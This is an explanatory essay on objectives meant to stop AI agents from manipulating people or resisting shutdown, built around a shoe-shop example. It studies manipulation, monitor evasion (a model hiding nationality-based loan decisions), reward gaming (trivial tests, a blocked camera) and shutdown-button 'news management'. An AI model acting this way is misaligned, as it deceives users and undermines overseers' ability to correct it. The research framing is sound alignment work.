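We can now calculate the score of each message in the shoe shop when some routes don't count. We take silence as the default and, for now, hold what the shopper wants fixed.

Suppose first that the designer treats her choice as delicate and closes the whole route through it. The model then assigns her the choice she would have made if the assistant had stayed silent, whatever it actually says. Every message scores 0.60 for satisfaction and 0.50 for blue sales, so the assistant gains nothing by pressing or informing her. If speaking carries any penalty, the assistant will stay silent. If it carries none, the objective gives the assistant no reason to prefer facts to nagging, and some accident of its training will determine which it does.

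The designer could instead close only the arrow from message to choice that bypasses her reasoning. To calculate the new scores, we need to assume that pressure adds no facts and has the same effect on her reasoning as silence. We also assume, as before, that facts affect her choice only through her reasoning.

| Message | Satisfaction, all routes | Satisfaction, only through her reasoning | Blue sales, all routes | Blue sales, only through her reasoning |
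|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Balanced facts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One-sided true facts for blue | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Pressure toward blue | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Pressure toward the colour she is predicted to want | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The proposal works as intended for an assistant that wants the shopper to be satisfied. Pressuring her toward what the assistant predicts she wants had ranked first, at 0.95, but now scores the same as staying silent. Giving her balanced facts now ranks first, at 0.90. Nobody had to choose a weight for autonomy or estimate how much she minds being nagged.

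If an assistant wants to sell blue shoes, the objective also removes the advantage of pressure toward blue, but it doesn't change the assistant's goal. One-sided facts, which the cut doesn't affect, now score highest, at 0.775.

The fourth row also shows a drawback of closing a route, which is that the score then ignores harm done along it as well as good. Pressure toward blue lowers actual satisfaction to 0.50, but the message scores 0.60, no worse than silence. An ordinary assistant scored on satisfaction would have avoided it. The designer can add a separate penalty for pressure, but must then define pressure, which closing the route had seemed to make unnecessary.

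The result also depends on the assumption about pressure. A clerk who nags the shopper by repeating that the red pair leaks is giving her a fact, and the effect of that fact would still count. The effect of the nagging itself would also count if the shopper reasoned that giving in would get her some peace.

Now suppose that a message can change what a shopper wants. A slick advertisement makes half of the people who came for red want blue instead, and then gives everyone balanced facts. Three quarters of the shoppers now want blue, so blue sales rise to 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70. If the designer treats the want as delicate and calculates the sales score from the want each shopper arrived with, the extra 0.20 doesn't count, and the advertisement scores 0.50, the same as balanced facts alone.

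For satisfaction, the advertisement and plain balanced facts both score 0.90 under the same objective, so the assistant is indifferent between them. Judged by what people wanted on arrival, the advertisement scores only 0.70. The half of shoppers who came for blue and the quarter who came for red and still want it succeed 90 per cent of the time, but the converted quarter go home with red only 10 per cent of the time. The assistant is not trying to convert anyone, in the sense that it has no reason to, but it also has no reason to hold back if converting people happens to be easy.

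### Choosing what to impute

The designer has to supply, or *impute*, the values the delicate state would have had under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

The most principled option is a **policy baseline**. The designer picks a policy that everyone trusts, simulates how the delicate state would develop if the agent followed it, and imputes the result. In the shop, this policy might be to say nothing, or to answer questions and do nothing else. This requires simulating the shopper well enough to work out what she would have come to want if the agent had followed that policy.

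If no such simulation exists, the designer can use a **state baseline**, an assumed rule for how the delicate state changes by itself. For example, the rule might be that people's taste in shoes drifts toward whatever is in fashion. The rule needs no model of the agent's conduct, but the designer has to know how tastes drift without a recommender's influence, and there may be few people left to observe who are free of it.

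The simplest option is a **fixed state**, where the calculation freezes the delicate state at its value when the agent decides. The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks does this. Freezing is reasonable when the state is easy to record and changes slowly. It suits one visit to a shoe shop better than ten years with a personal assistant, because a person would change a good deal in that time even without the assistant's influence.

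Whichever option the designer picks, the imputed values must not depend, even indirectly, on the agent's present action. Otherwise the objective will again include the path it was meant to remove. A careless engineer could make this mistake by estimating a shopper's "natural" want from a questionnaire the shopper fills in after talking to the assistant.

The imputed values also shouldn't depend on the policy the agent is currently learning, because if they did, the usual guarantees that training will converge would no longer apply. Taylor's objective does depend on the agent's own behaviour, which is why its AI had to find a balance between two actions.

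The default matters more in some cases than in others. If the shoe assistant's default were balanced facts instead of silence, and the designer closed the whole route through the shopper's choice, every message would score 0.90 for satisfaction instead of 0.60. The scores would still be equal, so the assistant would behave the same way. In the button example, the default did change the behavior, because the state of the button determines which action is better.

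A default can also be bad. Suppose shoppers in this town are used to nagging, and the designer takes pressure toward blue as the default because it is what normally happens. If the designer closes only the arrow around a shopper's reasoning, the model will score every message as if she were being nagged at the same time. Facts might then appear to make little difference to what she buys, and the assistant would have little reason to give them. Farquhar and colleagues call the imputed values "natural", but somebody still has to decide how people ought to be treated when the agent isn't trying to influence them.

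### Why experiments cannot settle the scores

An experimenter can measure the total effect of each message by assigning messages to shoppers at random and counting what they buy. A path-specific score also requires the choice a shopper would make if one message shaped her reasoning while a different message affected her choice directly, and no shopper can be observed making that choice.

In a simple graph, we can sometimes calculate the answer anyway, as we did for the shoe shop. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* notes that Pearl's formula needs stronger assumptions than an ordinary experiment does. Roughly, the background factors that shape a shopper's reasoning after one message must be independent of those that shape her choice after another. We can't check this directly, because it concerns the same visit under two different messages, and we can observe only one.

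In more complicated graphs, even these assumptions may not be enough. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows which graphs have this problem, and *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) states the condition clearly. The problem arises when the action affects a variable along an open route, and that variable affects the outcome along both an open route and a closed one. Such a variable is called a *recanting witness*, because the calculation has to give it one value for the open route and a different value for the closed one.

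Suppose the variable is whether a shopper stays long. A long visit gives her more to think about, which is a route that counts, and also tires her out, which is a route that doesn't. Half of all shoppers stay long if they hear nothing, and half stay long if they hear balanced facts. Suppose also, artificially, that a shopper buys blue if her reasoning and her tiredness come from visits of the same length, and red if they don't. Any real visit has only one length, so everyone buys blue.

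To score balanced facts, we combine the reasoning a shopper would have after the facts with the tiredness she would have after silence. In one shop, the same people stay long whichever message they get, so their reasoning and tiredness match, and balanced facts score 1 for blue sales. In another shop, the facts drive away everyone who would have stayed and keep everyone who would have left, so reasoning and tiredness never match, and balanced facts score 0. No experiment can tell the two shops apart, because in both, half the shoppers stay long and all shoppers buy blue whichever message they get, and nobody can make the same visit twice.

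According to Farquhar and colleagues, this problem affects their objective whenever the interaction lasts longer than one step. The assistant's current action changes the ordinary state of the world, such as which shoes are on the counter. That state then affects the reward directly, which counts, and also affects what the shopper later wants, which doesn't count.

They see two options. In a simulation, the designer can replay a visit with the same background factors and a different message, so the score is well defined, though its accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated shopper is. Outside a simulation, milder assumptions may at least put limits on the score. They also point out that if the designer imputes the wrong wants, the assistant will misjudge which message is best but still gain nothing by changing the real wants, as long as the imputed ones don't depend on the message.

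*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory that makes questions about routes testable in future randomised trials, without combining two versions of the same event. In the shoe shop, an experimenter might try to separate the facts in a sales talk from its manner, giving some shoppers a printed sheet of the facts and others the manner without the facts. This would be a good test where the two can be separated, but it is hard to see how to separate them when a message's influence depends on how it presents a fact, as when the surgeon chooses between quoting survival and death rates.

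### How much influence travels through somebody else's decisions

A related measure could help an inspector who wants to know how much of an agent's influence depends on how other people respond to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulated intensive care unit where an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, but would have lived if the AI had recommended E. E may be the better treatment, or recommending it might have prompted the clinician to step in and do something else that saved the patient.

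To separate these explanations, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three imaginary worlds:

1. The AI recommends E, and we record everything the clinician then does.
2. The AI recommends C, and we record everything the AI does afterwards.
3. The AI recommends C and goes on as in the second world, but the clinician acts as in the first.

The *agent-specific effect* through the clinician is the difference in the patient's chances between the third world and the second. They show that a path-specific effect, which compares only two worlds, can give strange answers. Consider a clinician who ignores the AI's recommendations but takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. A recommendation can still affect what the clinician does by changing the patient's condition. One natural path-specific measure assigns this influence zero because it closes the arrow from the treatment to the patient's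 next state. If we open that arrow, the measure can attribute an effect to the clinician even when the clinician never overrides anything.

In the simulations, the researchers took cases where the patient died and looked for single changes of action that would have given at least an 80 per cent chance of avoiding the death. They also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. At a trust level of 0.6, the effect through the clinician was above 0.75 for nearly 40 per cent of the AI's life-saving alternatives. Those recommendations would have helped largely because of how the clinician would have responded. The effect through the clinician fell as trust increased, reaching zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

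Like path-specific effects, agent-specific effects have the recanting witness problem, and experiments can't generally measure them when the outcome comes more than one step after the action. Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this by assuming *noise monotonicity*, which means that each variable's values can be ordered so that raising its background factor never moves it down the order. In a test where they knew the true model, using the wrong order could cause large errors, but the hospital results changed little under five other orders.

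The measure shows how much of an influence goes through a person, but not whether the influence respects her. In the shoe shop, the shopper's choice is the last step before the purchase, so every effect on her satisfaction goes through her. Compared with silence, pressing her toward what she is predicted to want has an agent-specific effect of 0.35, and giving her balanced facts has one of 0.30, so by this measure pressure works through her decisions slightly more than information does. The measure is more informative about an assistant that can also act on its own, for example by ordering shoes for her. An inspector should check whether those orders follow her instructions if they make up most of the assistant's sales, and should read its messages if most sales come from what it gets her to do.

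## Checking what an agent with such an objective still does

An agent with a path-specific objective may still change a delicate state as a side effect, just as the shoe assistant might change the preferences of shoppers who came for red shoes. Researchers have built small simulated worlds to test how such agents behave.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues first tested their objective in a game where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, most of the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. A person standing beside a river blocks the short path.

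| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, game ends | Reward 1, game ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, game ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, person falls into the river | Reward 0, nothing changes |

An ordinary agent barges the person out of the way, takes the short path and collects a reward of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and uses the fixed-state baseline, so it scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path. Under that scoring, barging doesn't clear the short path and taking it is worth 0, so the agent goes the long way for a reward of 1.

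In a game this simple, a designer could get the same behaviour by adding a penalty of 11 for barging, which would bring the ordinary agent's total down to −1. Farquhar and colleagues used the penalty only to check how their agent behaved. They designed the objective for cases where nobody knows how to specify such a penalty.

The agent still responds to where the person is. If he has already fallen into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. To show this, the researchers gave the agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes barged by accident and then took the path it had opened. Its average reward rose to 1.43, while its average score with the fine included was 0.9. They think we often want this behaviour, because the agent adapts to a changed world without trying to change it. The objective would give the agent no reason to pull the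 person out of the river, even if the game allowed it.

The objective has a bigger problem, which appears if we add a narrow path along the bank to the game. The path has a reward of 1.1, and anyone who runs along it knocks the person into the water. The agent scores the path as if he stayed where he is, so the path gets the full 1.1 and the agent takes it. The agent gains nothing from his fall, but the effect on him is the same as if it did.

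### A recommender that changes people anyway

The second experiment used a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network picks articles for users and earns a point for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often. All users become a little more interested in whatever topics they see. Many networks learn side by side for 2,000 steps, and every ten steps copies of the best performers replace the worst. This copying favours networks whose users have become predictable.

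Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate. They changed the score that decides which networks to copy, and tried each of the three baselines from the last section. The fixed-state baseline used the interests people started with. The policy baseline used the interests they would have had after random recommendations. The state baseline assumed that each person's favourite topic would grow slightly more attractive on its own.

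Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

But people's interests still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender causes faster drift because it keeps showing people the same topics. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves the networks to different users at every step, reduced drift at first by slowing the networks' learning. But it eventually made the networks more accurate, and drift increased.

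The simulation assumes that people come to like what they see, so some drift was inevitable, and we can learn nothing about real readers from its size. The conflict between accuracy and drift is more worrying because it arises whenever exposure increases interest. In those cases, a recommender that does its permitted job better will change people more, even if it has no incentive to change them.

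### Why stability is hard to prove

Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable delicate state to a puzzle box, which opens at once under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They hope some human attitudes are like this. Political beliefs, for instance, already survive pressure from many directions.

They also compare stability to the difference between safety and security in computing. A program that makes you type a folder's name before deleting it protects against accidental deletion, but not against someone who wants to destroy the folder. Removing an agent's incentive to interfere with something protects it from deliberate interference. Whether it survives then depends on its stability, meaning how well it withstands accidents.

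One example of ordinary behaviour with bad results can prove that a state is unstable, but proving that it is stable is much harder because the proof has to cover everything an agent might do for other reasons. No delicate state is stable against every possible behaviour, since deliberate manipulation can by definition easily harm it. A designer therefore has to say which behaviours are likely and then observe how people respond to them. Stability will be a matter of degree, and it may change when the agent changes.

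A state that withstands random influence may not withstand useful influence. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user for whom the most interesting articles are also the ones that would radicalise her. A recommender that tries only to interest her will radicalise her more reliably than one that picks articles at random. Testing a delicate state with random recommendations could miss this effect.

### Two games about deception

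Cutting a causal route can also remove influence that people want. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) found this in two small games.

In the first game, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and the enemy sees that choice before deciding whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The army earns 2 if the enemy doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. An honest army, which defends only when strong, averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because the enemy attacks whenever it retreats. An army that always defends averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, because the enemy takes it to be strong. An agent trained without any safeguard learned to always defend.

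The path-specific agent trained in a version of the game in which its move could not affect the enemy's decision. The only reward it could still gain was for making the move that suited it, so it learned to be honest.

In the second game, one player sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a signal to another player, who bets on the number. The sender usually earns something when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more if the other player bets on the next number instead. An agent with no safeguard learned to lie on those occasions. The path-specific agent learned nothing, because it could earn only by influencing the other player's bet. The shoe assistant had the same problem when the designer closed the whole route through the shopper's choice.

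Sahbane and colleagues compared this with *shielding*, a method that starts from a policy known to be safe and adopts a better one only if it passes a check. Their check looks for deception in every possible situation in the game. They count it as deception when one player intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief, and the first player doesn't share that belief. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games.

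This result clearly favors shielding in games small enough for a computer to check every case. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from and a definition of what to avoid, and path-specific objectives were appealing because they might not need that definition. In the shoe shop, a check for false beliefs would allow nagging and perhaps the one-sided facts.

The path-specific agent was also honest in the first game partly by luck. Suppose a weak army has its own reason to defend its position, perhaps because its supplies are there. An agent that ignores its effect on the enemy will defend whether it is strong or weak, and the enemy will be just as mistaken as before. Under Sahbane and colleagues' definition, this isn't deception, because the army doesn't intend to cause the enemy's decision.

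### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets credit for rewards that its action brings about many steps later. Under MONA, it gets credit only for the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. This approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future, made without seeing how things turn out.

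An influence diagram of MONA still has paths from the agent's present action to its present reward and to the overseer's approval, but later states and rewards no longer count toward the agent's objective. The paper proves that the agent therefore has no incentive to control them. Unlike a path-specific objective, MONA doesn't require a designer to name a delicate state or impute values for it, because it excludes everything after the present step.

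One test used simulated loan applications and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time.

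With ordinary training, the model almost never mentioned nationality but still used it. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably, and described the same finances as worrying when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English". Over many applications, this intervention showed that nationality was causing the decisions. The same swap made no real difference to the model trained with MONA. (The monitor may not explain why the ordinary model hid what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model hid them anyway.)

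In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivial tests, which bad programs could pass. Models trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, thorough tests.

The benefit disappears if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan test, the overseer's approval of a rewritten application depended on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made. The model learned to convey nationality through the application's tone, and the copy detected it.

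A third test used a grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees the first box go in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the published results for neural networks trained on this task. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time. These figures depend on a perfect overseer, so Heath replaced it with one that had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had about 1,500 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so its result is weak evidence about how well learned approval could eventually work.

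MONA adds protection for a shopper against slow manipulation by an assistant. The assistant would get no credit for spending months making her dependent on it so that she buys more next year. But it could still gain by manipulating whoever gives the approval, as long as it does so in a single step. The MONA researchers say their method can't prevent sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. An automated approver isn't a sure defence either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict human preferences sometimes favoured replies that could disempower the user.

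MONA also has the drawback that an agent won't learn brilliant plans nobody would have predicted, because the overseer approves only of plans that make sense in advance. In early 2025, its developers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring instead.

### Indifference to the instruction to stop

Designers have also tried to make agents indifferent to whether a person gives an instruction, so that they have no reason to talk her out of it. This work goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which defines a corrigible system as one that tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. Such a system also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and makes sure that its programmers can still correct it as it changes and builds other systems. Finally, it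 "must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers". Without this requirement, a system could obey every order to shut down but still manipulate its programmers so that they never wanted to give one.

Soares and colleagues think that penalising manipulation, the obvious way to enforce the clause, generally fails. The system still gains if its programmers come to believe something convenient to it, so it looks for ways of influencing them that the definition of manipulation doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

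They therefore examined *utility indifference*, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's that pays the system compensation for being shut down. If R_N is its normal reward, R_S its reward for shutting down properly, and a its first action, it receives

R_N if nobody presses the button, and R_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where f(a) = E[R_N if not pressed] − E[R_S if pressed], both calculated for action a. Suppose the system expects 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down. The compensation is then 8, so it expects 10 either way. Soares and colleagues prove that such a system won't pay anything to change the chance that someone presses the button. It still shuts down when someone does.

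One of the agent's two serious faults is that, until someone presses the button, it plans as if nobody will. If it writes software to run the machinery on a building site, it makes no effort to ensure that the machinery stops when someone presses the button.

The system can also "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected reward "if not pressed" would be 10, and the compensation would make the pressed case worth 10 as well. The system therefore builds the arm, because doing so raises its expected reward from 5 to 10.

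*Causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces "if not pressed" with an intervention. The system adds up what it would get if something outside its control kept the button up and what it would get if something outside its control pushed it down:

E[R_N | do(not pressed)] + E[R_S | do(pressed)].

Fixing the button's position from outside doesn't change the coin, so the arm no longer helps. The system also has a reason to build machinery that stops, because it prepares for both possibilities. This is a path-specific objective that closes the route from the system's first action to the instruction. But in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor points out that the objective gives the system strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. The system has to plan for worlds where people want the button down but it stays up.

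According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), researchers have made little progress since 2015 on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

Another problem with both kinds of indifference is that a system with no stake in what a person asks for has no reason to help her ask well. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example in which an AI can manipulate its operator, who is equally likely to want it on or off. She asks for what she wants unless the AI manipulates her, in which case she may fail to ask it to stop when she should. Manipulating her also happens to raise the AI's normal reward, even with her request held fixed, so both kinds of indifferent AI do it. They then do exactly what she asks, but she sometimes asks for the wrong thing and loses 4. On average she ends up at −¼, when shutting the AI down would have left her at 0. As in the example of the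 narrow path along the river, the agent has no reason to want the harm but gets something else from the action that causes it.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt set out what must be true for a person to be safe with such a system. Their main example is a very capable chatbot trained to keep people talking as long as possible. A user may want to continue or to stop. The chatbot can shape the conversation to influence whether she asks it to stop, and if she does ask, it can ignore her, for example by opening a new window. They call the chatbot *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

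**Obedience** means the chatbot would certainly shut down if she told it to. The test is an intervention on her request, so it covers requests she would never make. The chatbot must also stop any other programs it has started.

The user is **vigilant** if she asks the chatbot to stop whenever letting it continue is worse for her on average than stopping it, given what she can observe. She may also ask when she doesn't need to. The chatbot has to behave so that she is always vigilant.

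**Caution** means that if the chatbot were shut down at that point, she would on average be no worse off than a neutral level, set at 0. This stops it from making itself indispensable. Suppose, for example, that it has taken over all her passwords, so that losing it would leave her at -5 and keeping it leaves her at -3. She sensibly keeps it, and it would stop if she asked, but she is still 3 worse off than if she had never used it.

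A chatbot that meets all three conditions can't make her worse off on average. The argument for this has two cases, depending on what she has observed by the time she decides whether to ask it to stop.

1. In some situations, letting the chatbot continue would be worse for her than stopping it. Because she is vigilant, she asks it to stop, and because it is obedient, it does. She gets exactly what stopping gives her.
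2. In all other situations, what the chatbot goes on to do is at least as good for her, on average, as stopping it.

So in every situation she does at least as well as she would if the chatbot stopped. Her expected benefit, averaged over the situations, is therefore at least what she would get if it always stopped at that point, which caution guarantees is at least 0.

The proof doesn't require the chatbot to have any intentions. An inspector could in principle check the conditions from the chatbot's behaviour and its effects on the user. But vigilance and caution depend on what is good for her, so building them in directly requires knowing her true utility function. A designer who knew that function could have the chatbot maximise it, and would have much less need for her instructions. Carey and Everitt hope that other methods could come close enough, such as having AI advisers debate a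 plan in front of her or favouring actions that are easy to reverse. They warn that ensuring vigilance with certainty is a strict requirement.

### The same result by two routes

Suppose continuing the conversation is worth 1 to half of users and −1 to the other half, and stopping is worth 0. One chatbot does what each user asks without manipulating anyone. Another manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they ask.

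| | User who wants to continue | User who wants to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey: she asks it to | Continue | Stop |
| Respect and obey: it | Continues | Stops |
| Manipulate and invert: she asks it to | Stop | Continue |
| Manipulate and invert: it | Continues | Stops |

Both policies are worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ on average, which is the value Carey and Everitt give for the respectful policy in their version. They call a policy *shutdown aligned* if it stops whenever stopping would be better for the user, whatever she asks for. Both policies are shutdown aligned.

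Only the first chatbot is shutdown instructable, because the second is disobedient. With these payoffs, the second chatbot's users still count as vigilant, because vigilance depends on what the chatbot will actually do. It will stop whenever it should, so no user needs to ask it to.

To separate the two policies further, Carey and Everitt use *non-obstruction*, an idea from the AI researcher Alexander Turner. A policy is non-obstructive over a range of changes in what the user wants, and perhaps in what she asks for as a result, if under each change she would still do at least as well with the chatbot running as with it shut down. If she cared only about having her instructions followed, the manipulate-and-invert policy would be worth −1 to her, while shutting down the chatbot would be worth 0, so the policy is obstructive.

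They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that leaves her vigilant. One half of the proof is the argument above without its last step. For the other half, if the chatbot would disobey in a single rare situation, we can describe a user who finds herself in that situation, tells it to stop, and suffers so much because it doesn't that she would have been better off shutting it down from the start. A similar argument works for a lapse in vigilance.

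The manipulative policy is also fragile, because the chatbot has to know exactly how its manipulation changes what people ask for. Carey and Everitt show this with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI tries to learn a person's hidden preferences and satisfy them. In their example, an operator wants one of three things. The AI believes it can manipulate her into naming the next thing on the list, so it does so and then corrects for the error. If its belief is right, she gets slightly more than ⅔. If she is immune to the manipulation, the correction is wrong and she gets −⅔. An AI that leaves her alone and does what she says gets her ⅔ in both cases.

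They also prove that a shutdown-aligned agent must let the human reach an accurate request, and then follow it, if the agent is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't shut down every time, and is unsure enough about what the human wants. This protects people from an AI that can't predict well what they want, but the protection weakens as the AI's predictions improve.

### Manipulation that the conditions allow

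Carey and Everitt's conditions are weaker than the 2015 clause, which forbids any attempt to manipulate. A shutdown instructable agent may influence a person's mood, her preferences, or her instructions about anything other than shutting down, as long as it does enough good to compensate. In their example, an AI cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. She is better off on balance, so if she is vigilant, she would let it continue. An agent might also manipulate her into being vigilant.

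They say that an agent meeting the conditions can't avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. The claim about withholding information is true only in a limited sense, because the conditions require the agent to inform the user only when she would otherwise let it run at an expected loss. Suppose that talking to a chatbot is worth 1 to a user on nine days out of ten and −5 on the tenth, and that only the chatbot knows which kind of day it is. If it never tells her, she can't tell the days apart, and each is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to her on average. She is right to let it continue, so she counts as vigilant, and the chatbot can meet the other two conditions as well. If it warned her about the bad days, she would average 0.9.

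The shop assistant that presses each shopper toward the colour it predicts she wants could also meet all three conditions, as long as it stops when she tells it to. If we judge only by the shoes she takes home, she does better when it presses her than when it says nothing, so a vigilant shopper has no reason to stop it.

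## Telling advice from manipulation when both pass through the person's reasoning

Blocking the causal path that bypasses a shopper's reasoning removes the advantage of nagging her, but not the advantage of giving her one-sided facts, because those work through her reasoning. Checking whether a message improves her beliefs may not catch one-sided facts either. A commenter on Byrnes's post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* pointed out that if someone starts out wrong or unsure what she wants, a manipulator can probably steer her with statements that only make her beliefs more accurate.

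One proposal, from an online discussion of reward hacking, defines manipulation as influence that crosses a boundary around the whole person. The boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables through which all influence between a system and its surroundings passes. The model is a bacterium's membrane, where influence is acceptable if it enters through channels the bacterium controls but not if it pierces the membrane. A person's membrane would include her skin, her senses and her way of interpreting what she perceives.

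Tom Everitt, who helped develop the graphical test for incentives, asked whether all information would cross this boundary, since anything a person sees or hears changes her brain. He also doubted that the Markov blanket adds much. Someone still has to define the boundary so that a covert appeal counts as bypassing it and an ordinary remark doesn't, though both arrive through the eyes and ears. The proposal works for a drug slipped into someone's coffee, but it can't separate one-sided facts from balanced ones, because both reach the shopper through the same senses and get the same attention.

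### Whether her wants make a difference

Another approach is to compare what people with different preferences choose after the same influence. It comes from a comment on Stuart Armstrong's post *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, which is about how an AI that can predict people's decisions could avoid manipulating them. The commenter imagined asking an AI for help choosing shoes. If the commenter would end up with blue shoes whatever they had preferred before, the AI is probably manipulating them. A non-manipulative AI would add to the buyer's knowledge and let the choice depend on the buyer's preferences.

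We can calculate this for the shoe shop. As before, a is the chance that a shopper buys blue if she wants blue, and b is the chance that she buys blue if she wants red. *Responsiveness* is how much her choice would change if she wanted the other colour, which is a − b. It is 1 if she always gets the colour she wants and 0 if what she wants makes no difference. The last two columns show how each message changes her chance of getting the colour she wants, compared with silence.

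| Message | Responsiveness | Responsiveness through her reasoning only | Change if she wants blue | Change if she wants red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced facts | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| One-sided true facts for blue | 0.35 | 0.35 | +0.35 | −0.20 |
| Pressure toward blue | 0 | 0.20 | +0.35 | −0.55 |
| Pressure toward the colour she is predicted to want | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.35 | +0.35 |

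Pressure toward blue scores 0 for responsiveness, as the commenter would want, but counting satisfied customers can hide this. If 80 per cent of shoppers happen to want blue, the pressure gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77 per cent of them the colour they want, compared with 60 per cent under silence. The pressure then looks like good service, even though shoppers are equally likely to buy blue whichever colour they want.

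Pressure toward the colour the assistant predicts she wants scores 0.90, higher than balanced facts. When half of shoppers want each colour, the chance that a shopper gets what she wants is ½ + ½(a − b), so ranking messages by responsiveness always gives the same order as ranking them by success. Armstrong's thread includes another idea with the same fault, that an AI should preserve people's ability to achieve their goals. The commenter who raised it noticed that it would let the AI manipulate people into having what they want, and that some people object to this even when it is for their own good.

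We can fix this case by counting only the responsiveness that comes through her reasoning. If pressure leaves her reasoning the same as silence would, both kinds of pressure score 0.20, the same as silence, and balanced facts score highest at 0.80.

One-sided facts score 0.35, higher than silence, so a rule against lowering responsiveness would allow them even though shoppers who want red do worse. A stricter rule, in the spirit of Turner's non-obstruction, would exclude one-sided facts by requiring that no shopper do worse than under silence, whatever she wants. Balanced facts satisfy this rule and also work through the shopper's reasoning. Silence is the only other message in the table that meets both conditions.

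A reply in Armstrong's thread offers a counterexample in which a clerk tells people that the shop has only blue shoes left. Everyone who buys goes home with blue, but the clerk may be telling the truth. It helps to compare this with what would have happened if he had said nothing. If the shop has no red shoes, a shopper's preference for red would have made no difference even then. If there are red shoes in the back room, the clerk has taken that option from her.

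Good reasons that apply to everyone are a harder problem for the test. If the red pair leaks, honest advice will send nearly all shoppers home with blue, and the test will flag it as manipulation. One could reply that the test varied the wrong want, since most people want dry feet, and a shopper who needed red shoes only for a photograph might still buy them. But the designer would then have to list the wants that matter, and a manipulator could exploit the list. A commenter on Byrnes's post who proposed a similar test imagined an AI that uses a person's reactions to choose between pushing pink ponies and magenta mermaids. The outcome depends a little on the person, but much less than it would after real advice.

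Another objection in Armstrong's thread is that the test requires us to judge what people would otherwise have done, and a manipulator could corrupt that judgement too. The commenter who gave the shoe example replied that the test was a helpful way to think about manipulation, not an unbreakable definition. That seems good enough for an inspector with records of many shoppers, but it isn't enough for an objective that a capable agent will try hard to maximise.

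### Whether the want is still hers

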